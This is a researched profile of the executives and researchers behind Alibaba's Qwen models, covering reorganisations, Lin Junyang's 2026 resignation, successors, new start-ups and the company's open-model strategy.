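# The people behind Alibaba's Qwen models and Alibaba Cloud AI

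## Zhou Jingren, Jia Yangqing and the organisation that produced Qwen

Qwen is a family of AI models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group, launched in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen. Some of the models read and write text; others also handle images, sound or video. Five people have represented this work publicly. Zhou Jingren ran the laboratory that developed Qwen. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, was its technical lead until he resigned in March 2026, and Liu Dayiheng now heads the Qwen language models. Jia Yangqing ran Alibaba's data and machine-learning platforms until 2023. Eddie Wu is the group's chief executive.

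Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes how the model follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. In its technology forecast for 2023, Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, said the commercial reason for this split is that a developer can train the big model once and then adapt it to many tasks. An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers set during training, that anyone can download. Its developer might not publish the training data and code, but press reports tend to call all such models "open-source". An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results.

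### Alibaba Cloud, DAMO Academy and Tongyi Lab

Alibaba Cloud, which started in September 2009, rents out computing power and software over the internet. GeekWire noted that it grew out of the systems Alibaba needed to handle millions of shopping transactions, much as Amazon Web Services grew out of Amazon's. By 2021 it was the world's third-largest provider of rented computing infrastructure, with 9.5% of the market, according to Gartner figures that Caixin's Ward Zhou (2022) cites in *Alibaba CEO Takes Charge of Key Cloud Business in Executive Reshuffle*. It still led China's public cloud market, but its share had fallen from 38.6% to 34.5% in a year.

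Alibaba founded its research institute, DAMO Academy, in 2017. DAMO stands for Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, announced the institute at that year's Apsara Conference, the cloud unit's annual event in Hangzhou, and promised to spend more than 100 billion yuan on research within three years. Its laboratories worked on language, vision, self-driving vehicles and the "city brain", a system for managing traffic and other urban services.

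DAMO was never purely academic. In 2022 Yu and Xu reported in the Chinese technology outlet Leifeng that DAMO's laboratories had experimented the previous year with taking on revenue targets and selling their inventions through Alibaba Cloud's sales force. The products were uneven, which angered some salespeople, and DAMO dropped the targets in 2022. Alibaba Cloud and DAMO had also been dividing staff between them since late 2021, so the merger of research and cloud that produced Qwen followed at least a year of reorganisation.

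The decisive reshuffle came on 29 December 2022, when Daniel Zhang, then Alibaba Group's chairman and chief executive, took direct charge of Alibaba Cloud from Zhang Jianfeng (Jeff Zhang), who kept DAMO, the chip unit T-Head and the Internet of Things department. Zhou Jingren became the cloud unit's chief technology officer (CTO) and a deputy head of DAMO. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reshuffles Cloud Business and DAMO Academy* reports that cloud revenue growth had fallen to 4% and that an outage in Hong Kong eleven days earlier had lasted more than fifteen hours. ChatGPT had come out a month before the reshuffle, but neither account of the reshuffle mentions it.

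Alibaba formed Tongyi Lab, the cloud unit's model laboratory, at about the same time, largely from DAMO's teams. The date is uncertain. An AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026) dates Zhou's appointment as the lab's head to late 2022. But in March 2023, Pandaily's *Alibaba's DAMO Academy Leaders Take Charge in AI Development* still listed the teams building Tongyi as DAMO laboratories. Most likely the researchers got a new boss before their teams were renamed. The vision team has since changed its name and appears on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as the Alibaba TongYi Vision Intelligence Lab.

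Pandaily's report is also the best guide to who did what a month before launch. Three laboratories were working on large models:

- The Language Technology Lab, which also worked on dialogue and machine translation, was under Huang Fei, who had come from IBM and Facebook. His predecessor, Si Luo, had left Alibaba.
- The Visual Intelligence Lab was under Zhao Deli, who was concentrating on generative and multimodal models. He had taken over from Xu Yinghui.
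- The Intelligent Computing Lab was officially Zhou Jingren's, but Zhou Chang, who had joined as a new graduate and worked on recommendation systems and multimodal models, ran it in practice.

Zhou Jingren led the Tongyi project across all three. When Qwen launched, he reported to Daniel Zhang, the group's chief executive, on the cloud side and to Zhang Jianfeng at DAMO. According to the timeline in Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026), which is also AI-generated, Lin Junyang headed the Qwen project from 2022 and reported to Zhou Jingren. The same digest calls Zhou Chang the former technical head of the large model. It is unclear from these accounts how Lin and Zhou Chang divided the work.

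In June 2023 Alibaba named Eddie Wu to succeed Daniel Zhang as group chief executive. Zhang was to stay on as head of the cloud unit, Hong Kong Free Press reported in *Tech giant Alibaba names new CEO and chairman amid China's economic slowdown* (2023). He gave up that job too in September, and Wu took both positions, while Zhou Jingren remained in his post.

### Zhou Jingren

Zhou worked on databases before he moved into AI. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China, took a doctorate in computer science at Columbia University in 2004, and then spent eleven years at Microsoft, four of them as a database researcher. The profile *ZHOU Jingren (周靖人)* (2026), by Tech Buzz China, credits him with work at Microsoft on SCOPE and on the infrastructure of the Bing search engine. SCOPE let analysts write queries in a language similar to SQL, the standard database language. It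 automatically split each job across thousands of servers, ran the pieces in parallel and reran any that failed.

That is good preparation for training large models, which also requires keeping thousands of processors busy on one job. The abstract of Zhou's 2026 talk to a database conference, *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale*, is almost entirely about this. Training needs software that computes and communicates at the same time, so that chips don't sit idle waiting for data, and that keeps running when individual machines fail. An agent may take many steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so post-training by trial and error has to run asynchronously, without every processor waiting for the slowest attempt. Serving the finished model to customers requires a trade-off among speed, cost and availability. The talk draws on Qwen and on Wan,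 Alibaba's video models.

Sources disagree about when Zhou joined Alibaba. Tech Buzz China and China Economic Review's *Alibaba names AI-lab leader as new group partner* give 2015, while a Fudan University page gives July 2016. GeekWire's report of his appointment as chief scientist of Alibaba Cloud probably settles the question, since it cites his LinkedIn profile, which listed him as a vice president of the group from June 2015. He seems to have joined the group in 2015 and moved into the cloud post in 2016, and later biographies have confused the two moves.

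As the cloud unit's chief scientist, Zhou managed engineers in China and the United States who worked on speech, language, images and large-scale machine learning. He also oversaw iDST, an earlier AI research institute at Alibaba. According to Yu and Xu, he moved to Alibaba's shopping business Taobao around 2019, where he reported to an executive one grade below him. At the end of 2020 he went to Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which never announced the appointment. A little over a year later he was back at DAMO as a deputy head, running the city brain laboratory. Caixin's timeline puts the DAMO title in late 2022, but Yu and Xu were already using it in spring 2022. Zhou's own conference biography mentions his work on search, recommendation and advertising but not his time at Ant.

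From the end of 2022, Zhou controlled both the laboratory that made the models and the technology of the cloud business that trained and sold them. At the Apsara Conference in September 2025, he presented updates to seven models, to Alibaba's AI infrastructure and to Bailian, the platform on which customers build with the models. His biography says that he "founded and led the development of" Qwen and Wan. This is a fair description of his authority, but much weaker evidence of who made the models' technical choices, and none of the accounts of his career credits him with a particular one.

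Zhou was then promoted to the Alibaba Partnership, the small group of executives that steers the company, in October 2025, according to Caixin. TMTPost's *据报道，阿里首席科学家周靖人已提交离职申请*, a 2026 news item about his rumoured resignation, gives the date as December, which may be when the news got out. The Partnership had shrunk from 28 members to 26 and then to 17 over three annual reports, so adding a model builder was significant. The columnist 正见TrueView (2026), in *周靖人走下主舞台* ("Zhou Jingren steps off the main stage"), cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that one of the main reasons for his promotion was Tongyi Lab's success in keeping Qwen ahead of rival models. Within eight months Alibaba had moved control of Qwen away from him and made him the group's chief scientist.

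### Jia Yangqing

Jia belongs in Qwen's history, though he never ran it, because he managed much of the computing platform that supported Alibaba's AI for four years and was already famous among engineers when he joined.

Jia became famous for Caffe, a deep-learning framework he created as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Before such frameworks, researchers had to write a lot of low-level code to try a new neural network. With Caffe, they described the network layer by layer in a text file, and the framework supplied fast code to train it on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip (GPU). Jia and seven co-authors published it in 2014 in a four-page paper, listed in dblp's *Yangqing Jia*, and made the code open source. Companies including Microsoft, Yahoo, Nvidia and Adobe adopted it.

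At Google Brain he worked on computer vision and on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and co-authored *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2015), an influential paper on image recognition. He then moved to Facebook's AI laboratory. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia close to acquiring AI cloud provider Lepton AI in nine-figure deal* (2025) reports that while there, he and Junjie Bai, later his business partner, helped develop PyTorch, which is now one of the field's standard tools.

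DAMO announced in March 2019 that Jia had joined Alibaba as a vice president of technology. He led the cloud unit's Computing Platform division, whose main products were MaxCompute, for processing very large datasets, and PAI, for building and running machine-learning models.

Jia's part in ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models, is a little less clear. Jiemian News' *Alibaba's cloud computing chief resigns to start new startup* says that DAMO launched the platform in 2022 and that Jia's teams developed it. Jia himself said only that his division's technology "supports" platforms such as ModelScope. Both accounts could be true if DAMO supplied the models and the name while Jia's engineers built the technology they ran on, but that is a guess. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) reports over 70,000 models on the platform,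 and growth from 1 million users in April 2023 to 16 million by the end of June 2025.

Jia resigned in March 2023, a few weeks before Qwen's launch. In his farewell post, which Pandaily translated in *Alibaba VP Yangqing Jia to Quit and Start Own AI Business*, he wrote that he had been drawn to Alibaba by "the unique contribution that cloud computing could bring to society". He thanked the company, made no complaint, and said he was moving on to the next challenge. He had not yet set up a company, he wrote, and was still handing over his team. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that he was planning an AI infrastructure start-up and already had investors lined up. Neither Jia nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, for Feng, Qu and Zhou's article *Alibaba's AI expert and cloud computing head Jia Yangqing quits*.

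QbitAI was right about the start-up. Jia and Bai founded Lepton AI that year with $11 million from the investors CRV and Fusion Fund. Lepton leased servers with Nvidia chips from cloud providers, rather than owning data centres, and rented them to its customers with software that made them easier to use. Developers could train an open model on Lepton, or deploy one and have Lepton detect errors and add machines as demand rose. In *Why Nvidia and CoreWeave Want to Buy AI Inference Startups*, Palazzolo, of the technology publication The Information, classed Lepton as an inference provider, a business that runs models for others.

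In April 2025, TechNode's *NVIDIA acquires Chinese GPU cloud startup Lepton AI* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia had bought the company, which had about 20 employees, for several hundred million dollars, and that both founders had joined Nvidia. The next month Nvidia announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace that connected developers to GPUs at many cloud providers. The often repeated price of $700 million did not appear until June 2026, when the research firm SemiAnalysis reported it and also reported that Jia had left Nvidia.

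Jia's reasons for leaving Nvidia are mostly conjecture. SemiAnalysis pointed to a product that had disappointed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to a quarrel over openness. Nvidia had reportedly planned to publish Lepton's core software by 2026, then decided against it. Huxiu's *创始人贾扬清从英伟达离职，英伟达收购LeptonAI仅一年即决裂* (2026) treats the quarrel as the fundamental cause. It takes his departure after one year as proof of his resolve, since founders' shares usually vest over three or four years, but its reporter had asked Jia and got no answer. 智东西's *曝贾扬清离开英伟达！公司去年48亿卖身* (2026) calls the motives speculation and notes that he might equally have negotiated to receive all his shares within a year.

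Jia became an adviser to Hyperbolic, a GPU cloud company, in June 2026 and announced his present company, Intent Lab, in July. Its product, Fleet, is a team of agents that turns a short statement of what someone wants into working software. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *贾扬清离开英伟达再创业！GLM-5.2速度飙6.3倍，一句话造的推理引擎* that Fleet rewrote Nvidia's software for running models without human intervention, raising the output of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on two server nodes from 102 to 647 tokens (word fragments) a second. Most of the gain came from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

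With the launch, Jia published his views on software in general. He argued that models already write code quickly, but that a gap remains between code that runs and software that a company would put into production and keep for years. He attributes the gap to the lack of a layer that turns a vague intention into a design, checks the result and keeps improving it in use, rather than to weak models. He expects such a layer to lead to far more software, much of it made for a single customer.

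Jia's record on open infrastructure is clearer than his recent statements. Caffe and PyTorch were open, and so was ONNX, a common format for moving models between frameworks. His co-founder had worked on ONNX. The only public parts of Lepton are its client library and command-line tools; the scheduler that assigns work to GPUs is not public. The reporter, 梦晨, suggests a commercial reason, which is that rivals could use an open scheduler to manage chips that Nvidia doesn't make. This is plausible, but Jia doesn't make that argument or blame Nvidia in the launch statements that the article quotes.

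### Other departures before 2026

Zhou Chang, who had run the Intelligent Computing Lab day to day, was probably Qwen's most damaging early loss. He left in 2024 for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lead the team working on images and video for its Doubao model. Alibaba then took him to arbitration under a non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a time. These details come from Caixin's AI-generated digest, which does not include the outcome of the arbitration.

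DAMO had been losing senior people for longer than that. According to TrueView's column, most of the institute's thirteen founding scientists have left or faded from view, and only Zhou Jingren was there throughout. The column doesn't list the thirteen, so the claim can't be checked name by name, but the departures on record are consistent with it. Zhang Lei, a senior researcher on the city brain, left at the end of 2021, and Hua Xiansheng, who headed the city brain laboratory, left in spring 2022. Yu and Xu also list Jin Rong and Wang Gang among those who had left. Wang had worked on delivery robots, and in September 2021 he was still predicting a fleet of 10,000 within three years. DAMO's self-driving team moved to Alibaba's logistics arm, Cainiao, in May 2023. Si Luo of the language laboratory had left by March 2023.

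Five well-known scientists have left, while Zhou Jingren was still at Alibaba in September 2026. This sample is skewed because departures make news more often than decisions to stay, and the reports don't establish that all five were among the thirteen. The claim that most have left is therefore unproven, though likely. The claim about Zhou Jingren is wrong if it refers to DAMO, since he spent roughly 2019 to 2021 at Taobao and Ant. Jia and Zhou Chang shouldn't count either way, because Jia arrived two years after DAMO's founding and Zhou Chang joined Alibaba as a new graduate.

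Yu and Xu thought the departures fairly ordinary at a time when AI scientists across China were leaving large companies for universities and start-ups. But they also said that DAMO's revenue targets had put pressure on its researchers. The departures did not stop Qwen. Hua, Zhang Lei and Wang were known for their work on city systems and robots, and by the time Alibaba turned to large language models, much of the work had passed to people of Zhou Chang's generation. One of them, Lin Junyang, had joined DAMO in 2019 straight from his master's degree.

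## Lin Junyang's work on Qwen, his resignation and his successors

Lin Junyang, born in 1993, took a bachelor's degree in English and a master's in linguistics at Peking University. At DAMO he started on practical language problems in search and recommendation. Dina (2026), in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, mentions software that generated text for Taobao's search. Lin then moved to multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. He worked on the M6 series of large models, its successor OFA, and Chinese-CLIP, a Chinese counterpart to the OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions.

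字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) credits Lin with leading both OFA and Chinese-CLIP, but the OFA paper's author list suggests a more collective effort. Lin is fourth of ten authors, Zhou Chang is the corresponding author, and Zhou Jingren is ninth. Three of the people who later ran Qwen were already publishing together in early 2022.

### OFA: one model for many tasks

Vision-and-language systems then often needed an extra component for each new task, such as a separate output layer for answering questions. *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) removed these components by treating every task as generating one sequence from another.

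This requires a shared vocabulary, which in OFA contains word fragments, codes for image patches, and tokens for positions. The model can write out a 256-by-256-pixel picture as a 16-by-16 grid of codes. It locates an object with four position tokens, which mark two opposite corners of a box around it.

An instruction in ordinary English then selects the task. Given a photograph and the question "What does the image describe?", the model outputs a caption. Asked which region a phrase describes, it outputs the four position tokens. Asked to fill in the blank middle of a picture, it outputs image codes.

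Training uses one formula for all these tasks. The model adjusts its parameters to minimise the loss

L = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, s)

where x is the input, s is the instruction and yᵢ is the i-th token of the correct answer. The loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability, whether that token stands for part of a word, a picture or a box. Large language models learn to predict text in almost the same way.

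The largest OFA model had 930 million parameters and was trained on 20 million public pairs of images and text. It scored 82.0 on a standard test of questions about pictures. Two rival models were trained on far more pairs but scored slightly lower. Florence scored 80.4 with 900 million pairs, and SimVLM scored 80.3 with 1.8 billion. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because OFA's pre-training included answering questions about pictures.

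With this design, adding an ability requires data and an instruction but no new part of the network, so a small group can cover many tasks with one model. The AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) calls Lin's early work fundamental to Qwen's multimodal architecture. OFA alone can't establish that, since it was a small model that predates Qwen. But Lin showed the same preference for one system over many separate ones in running the Qwen team.

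### How Lin ran the team

Caixin's digest and 字母榜 both date Lin's appointment as Qwen's leader to late 2022, when Alibaba formed Tongyi Lab, though the role became visible only when Qwen launched the following April. Cheng writes in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, that Lin took over in 2022 after Zhou Chang left. This conflicts with the 2024 date for Zhou Chang's move to ByteDance. 老编聊科技's *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026) calls Lin "one of" Qwen's technical leads from late 2022, so the two men probably shared the role until Zhou Chang left, after which Lin held it alone.

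By early 2026 the core Qwen team had just over 100 people, while ByteDance's equivalent, Seed, reportedly had nearly 2,000. Lin's group did its own pre-training and post-training and worked on language, images and code. It relied largely on PAI, Jia Yangqing's old platform, until mid-2025, when it began building its own infrastructure team.

Lin wanted these parts to work more closely together because he thought this would make training more efficient. The Qwen team proposed a merger with the Wan video team. When that failed, the team built its own image model, Qwen-Image. It also worked on speech and on models for controlling robots, though other Tongyi Lab teams were doing the same. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, which translates reports by 36Kr and LatePost, describes the team as starting to resemble a complete AI laboratory of its own.

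People close to Lin told LatePost that he thought team leaders' most important job was to recruit people better than themselves. He also spoke for Qwen in public, announcing models on X, posting job advertisements himself and thanking Elon Musk for praising a release. In 2025, at 32, he became the youngest employee to reach P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks.

Tongyi Lab then planned to break up his group. According to LatePost, separate teams would handle pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal work. 36Kr reported that these teams would merge with their counterparts elsewhere in the lab, including those working on Wan and on the Bailing speech models. Everyone would stay in Tongyi Lab, but Lin would manage less of the work. 字母榜 writes that he expected the split to slow development and make communication harder.

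There was a reasonable case for the plan, since several teams in one laboratory were building overlapping models. Competitors' practice doesn't settle whether it was right, since ByteDance organised its main Doubao models by training stage, while Tencent had recently put model training and infrastructure under one manager. Lin had wanted to combine Qwen with Wan. The plan would also have brought the two teams' work together, but not under him, so the disagreement was at least partly about who would be in charge.

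### The resignations of March 2026

On 2 March the Qwen team released four small Qwen3.5 models for devices such as smartphones. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) found three of them notably effective for their size; the one with two billion parameters takes up 4.57 gigabytes. Musk praised the models' "intelligence density" on X.

Lin submitted his resignation the next afternoon. At 00:11 on 4 March he announced it on X without giving a reason: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

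Reports differ on who left with him and when. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned on 4 March according to Caixin, but Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits*, gives 2 March. LatePost reported that he left on the same day as Lin, which fits Caixin's date better. Hui Binyuan, who led the coding models, had already gone to Meta in January, but 36Kr listed him among those who announced their departures alongside Lin. That list, which Willison quotes, is the only source for the departure of Li Kaixin, a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the vision and coding models. 36Kr also reported that many unnamed younger researchers resigned the same day as Lin.

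Tongyi Lab called an emergency staff meeting for around midday on 4 March, and 36Kr's account is the main source for what happened there. Eddie Wu, Zhou Jingren and Alibaba's chief people officer, Jiang Fang, answered questions. Liu Dayiheng, then the lead for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), spoke for the Qwen staff. The executives said that Qwen was expanding, that the changes had nothing to do with internal politics, and that the team would get more people and resources. Jiang conceded that management had communicated the changes badly.

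Staff asked why outside companies could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Qwen's own researchers were short of it. Zhou replied that the team had long worked under tight limits and that the difference had historical causes. He said a broader plan was on the way, but gave no details.

At about two o'clock Lin told his colleagues on WeChat to carry on as planned, without saying whether he might return. Wu sent staff a letter on 5 March, after the meeting. Caixin's digest reports that Alibaba had by then publicly restated its commitment to large models and to its open-source strategy. Lin's last day was 7 March.

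### Why Lin left

The planned split is the best-supported explanation for Lin's resignation, though the evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources. LatePost said only that his decision "likely" had something to do with the split, while Zhang called the two closely related. A 5 March headline in 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) cited an insider who attributed the departure to a dispute over changes to authority and responsibilities.

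Others linked the resignation to the hiring of Zhou Hao, who had worked on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind and was rumoured to be replacing Lin. Willison thought that a reorganisation putting Zhou Hao in charge of Qwen had triggered the resignation, but noted that he hadn't confirmed it. 36Kr reported that Zhou Hao's role was still under discussion on 4 March. LatePost said that he was taking over Yu's post-training work and reported directly to Zhou Jingren. If so, he wasn't replacing Lin, but his hiring was part of the split that was moving post-training out of Lin's control.

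The shortage of computing power and staff was a real grievance, and Zhou Jingren acknowledged it in front of the team. But the shortage had lasted for years, so it does little to explain why Lin resigned that week.

Commercial pressure is harder to assess. According to LatePost, some executives thought Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product", and others in the company questioned whether giving models away cost Alibaba paid business. Alibaba's Qwen app also trailed ByteDance's Doubao over the Lunar New Year holiday, peaking at 73.5 million daily users against Doubao's 145 million, according to QuestMobile figures that Zhang cites. This may explain why management wanted to reorganise, but it doesn't show what Lin himself was thinking.

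One colleague wrote in a public farewell to Lin that leaving "wasn't your choice", which encouraged rumours that Alibaba had forced him out. But outright dismissal looks unlikely, because 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted the resignation himself, and LatePost reported that it took the company by surprise. The accounts are compatible, since Lin could have resigned because Alibaba was taking away most of the job he wanted to do, and a friend might well say that this left him no choice.

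### Zhou Jingren's changing roles

Zhou Jingren took interim charge of Qwen while he was still Alibaba Cloud's CTO. Alibaba then reorganised its AI work three times in under three months. Southern Metropolis Daily's *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？阿里集团辟谣* (2026) sets out the dates:

- On 16 March Alibaba put Tongyi Lab and four other AI units into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu.
- On 8 April Wu turned Tongyi Lab into a full division, the Tongyi large-model division, with Zhou at its head. Zhou also became chief AI architect of a new group technology committee and gave up the post of cloud CTO.
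- On 8 June Alibaba merged that division with another unit, the Future Life Lab, to form Token Foundry, which Wu runs directly. Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist, with the job of setting up an AI research institute.

The April change gave Zhou more authority over models, though he lost the cloud post. The June change took the models away from him. 正见TrueView argues that his titles kept rising while his executive power shrank, and the June change supports this in the case of Qwen. A person with knowledge of the matter gave a more favorable view, telling Southern Metropolis Daily that the new post was a high recognition of Zhou's contribution. 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) contains nearly the same sentence without attribution, which suggests that both outlets worked from one company briefing.

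Within days there were rumours that Zhou had resigned. Alibaba denied them on 14 June and complained that people were organising to spread them. On 10 September Zhou spoke at a technology conference in Shanghai, still as the group's chief scientist. But he was not on the programme of the Apsara Conference later that month, where four speakers shared the kind of presentation he had given alone the year before.

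### Liu Dayiheng and Zhou Hao

Qwen had no permanent head for more than six months before Liu Dayiheng's appointment. TrueView dates the appointment to the day before the Apsara conference, where Liu presented Qwen's roadmap as its leader on 22 September. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* cites two employees for the appointment and describes the job more narrowly, as head of the large language models.

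Most of what is known about Liu's earlier career comes from 字母榜. He is from Zigong in Sichuan province and took all his degrees at Sichuan University, finishing his doctorate in computer science in 2020. His best-known early work was RikiNet, a system built for Google's Natural Questions competition, in which systems had to read an entire Wikipedia page to answer a question someone had typed into Google. RikiNet first filtered out irrelevant text and connected related passages that were far apart. It then predicted the short answer, the paragraph containing it and the type of answer, in that order. RikiNet led the competition for three months.

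Huawei hired Liu in 2020 through the top tier of its "genius youth" scheme, which took five people that year and paid up to two million yuan. He moved to DAMO's Language Technology Lab in 2021.

字母榜 credits Liu with leading the development of every Qwen language model from the first to Qwen3.5, which is a large claim because Lin was technical lead during that period. The two accounts could both be true if Liu ran the language models day to day while Lin oversaw the whole family. Liu rarely appeared in public before Apsara, whereas Lin posted constantly.

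The column also reports that Liu took charge of pre-training, post-training and coding after Lin left. If so, one person once again oversees the stages of training that Tongyi Lab had planned to separate. Liu may not oversee work on images and audio, since The Information's description of his job covers only language models. He had questioned the reorganisation on behalf of the staff in March, and he now seems to have much of the structure that Lin wanted to keep.

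Zhou Hao remains head of post-training, presumably under Liu. He earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China and his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2019. He then spent three years at Meta and about four at Google DeepMind. He led work for Gemini 3.0 on multi-step reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcome of a series of actions. He joined Quark, another Alibaba unit, in January 2026 and soon transferred to Tongyi Lab. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reports that he also co-led work on factual accuracy for Gemini 1.0's applications.

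On 27 November an online publisher reported that Zhou Hao had left. The Qwen team called the story a fabrication and said it would sue. In its statement, which 凤凰网's *Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026) reproduces, the team pointed out that the article had got his name wrong, writing 周浩 instead of the identically pronounced 周昊. The error suggests that the publisher had no documents and no close source, though it doesn't disprove the story.

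In March an investor told 36Kr that losing Lin's group could set Qwen back by six months to a year. Releases continued, with Qwen3.7 out by June, and 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026) dates Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, to 16 November. In September Qwen's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, ranked first on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index for agents but only seventh on the firm's general intelligence index. These rankings don't show whether Qwen lost ground, because nobody can say where it would have ranked if Lin had stayed.

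### Pragmatik Labs

Lin registered a company in Shanghai on 13 May, about two months after leaving Alibaba, and announced it on 12 August as Pragmatik Labs. It develops agents for "digital and physical worlds", some for office and other knowledge work and others for real environments. Both kinds need to reason, use tools, learn from feedback and coordinate their actions. At Alibaba, Lin's work on robots had overlapped with another team's, but in his own company he can put both kinds of agent in one group. The company had no product to show at its launch.

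The name comes from Lin's first subject. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how meaning depends on context, and Lin wrote that the name "just means being back to where it happens".

The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) led the first investment round. Tencent also invested, as did the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, which Dina notes is financed entirely by the city government. 每日经济新闻's *前阿里千问技术负责人林俊旸创办AI公司，估值20亿美元，腾讯跟投* (2026) reports a $2 billion valuation, citing an unnamed source. It also cites The Information's report that Gaorong and HSG each put in $100 million and Tencent $20 million.

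Lin controls 88% of the shares, directly and through two holding companies, and outside investors own 12%, according to company records. That is close to the 11% that $220 million would buy at a valuation of $2 billion. The records fit the reported ratio of investment to valuation, but they can't confirm the dollar amounts.

In November Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that a new round had valued Pragmatik at $5 billion. TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) and 凤凰网's *林俊旸AI公司完成新融资* (2026) relayed the story. The new investors included the carmaker Geely and the investment firm CDH, and neither they nor Pragmatik answered requests for comment. The round raised only tens of millions of dollars, which buys less than 2% of the company at that valuation. The higher valuation is therefore based on the sale of a much smaller stake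 than the first one was.

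## What Alibaba's AI leaders say about open models

Zhou Jingren, Lin Junyang and Liu Dayiheng have all publicly argued for giving Qwen models away. Zhou and Liu have mostly talked about access to AI, while Lin was the most candid about what Alibaba gets in return.

### The case for openness

Zhou first made the argument in August 2023, when Alibaba released Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter version of Tongyi Qianwen. He told reporters the aim was to "enable more developers to reap the benefits of generative AI", according to TechNode. That December, Alibaba released Qwen-72B, a model ten times larger, and Zhou added a commercial ambition. FutureCIO's *Alibaba Cloud open-sources more LLMs* (2023) quotes him as saying that Alibaba wanted "to become the most open cloud".

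At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Zhou Jingren argued that most developers and smaller companies can't afford to train and update a large model themselves. LongPort's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024) reports that he also said Alibaba's open models were on a level with GPT-4. Around the 2025 conference, he said only that Alibaba would keep investing in infrastructure and help the open-source community grow. Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, made a bolder claim that year, saying that Qwen had broken down the barriers between open and closed models, according to Shanghai Municipal Government.

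Zhou explained Alibaba's open models most fully in an interview with LatePost, published when the Qwen3 models were released in April 2025 and translated in Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. LatePost described him as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models. He gave two reasons for releasing them. He expected models to become a basic input to production and thought openness would spread them faster. He also thought outsiders would improve them, because companies try free models without hesitation and their engineers then send back feedback and new techniques.

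LatePost asked whether openness might reduce Alibaba's sales. Zhou replied that staying closed was riskier, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often develops faster. His examples were Android and Spark, a system for processing large datasets. Android fits Alibaba's case well, because Google gives it away and earns money from other products that run on it. But neither example shows that open AI models will catch up. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a March 2026 paper for a US congressional advisory commission, still put the best closed American models narrowly ahead.

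By January 2026 Zhou was making a more political case. He said on the state broadcaster CCTV that only a few companies can afford the computing power for advanced AI, and that a technology this important "shouldn't be owned by only a few players". He added that Chinese models might shape technical standards. The translation is in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. Liu made the same argument at the Apsara Conference in September. 字母榜 reports that he said AI should be a basic capability that people everywhere can obtain, use and build with. He promised that Qwen would stay open.

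Lin made a more practical argument in a 2024 WeChat post. He wrote that the developer community had given Alibaba "a lot of feedback" and that openness had helped it sell its models, because the developers using them "are mainly the core engineers at our potential customers". In *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models*, Cao contrasted this with the view of Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, who had said that opening his company's Ernie model would not be cost-effective. Baidu released open Ernie models the following year.

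### What Alibaba releases and what it keeps

Alibaba's early licences were generous but not fully open. Researchers could use Qwen-7B and Qwen-72B freely, and so could businesses with fewer than 100 million monthly active users. Larger businesses needed Alibaba's permission, but few companies other than Alibaba's biggest competitors would have reached that limit. A 2024 Qwen licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, kept the limit. It also required anyone who distributed another model they had improved using Qwen or its outputs to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in that model's documentation.

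Alibaba now releases many of the smaller models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no limit on users. It lets people modify a model, share it and sell products based on it.

Luong notes that most Chinese models described as open are only open-weight, and this is true of Qwen. The code Alibaba published with its first models helps people run and adapt them, but not repeat the original training. Alibaba disclosed neither the training data nor the methods for Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship of August 2026. Developers can therefore test and alter the model, but they can't rebuild it or check what it learned from.

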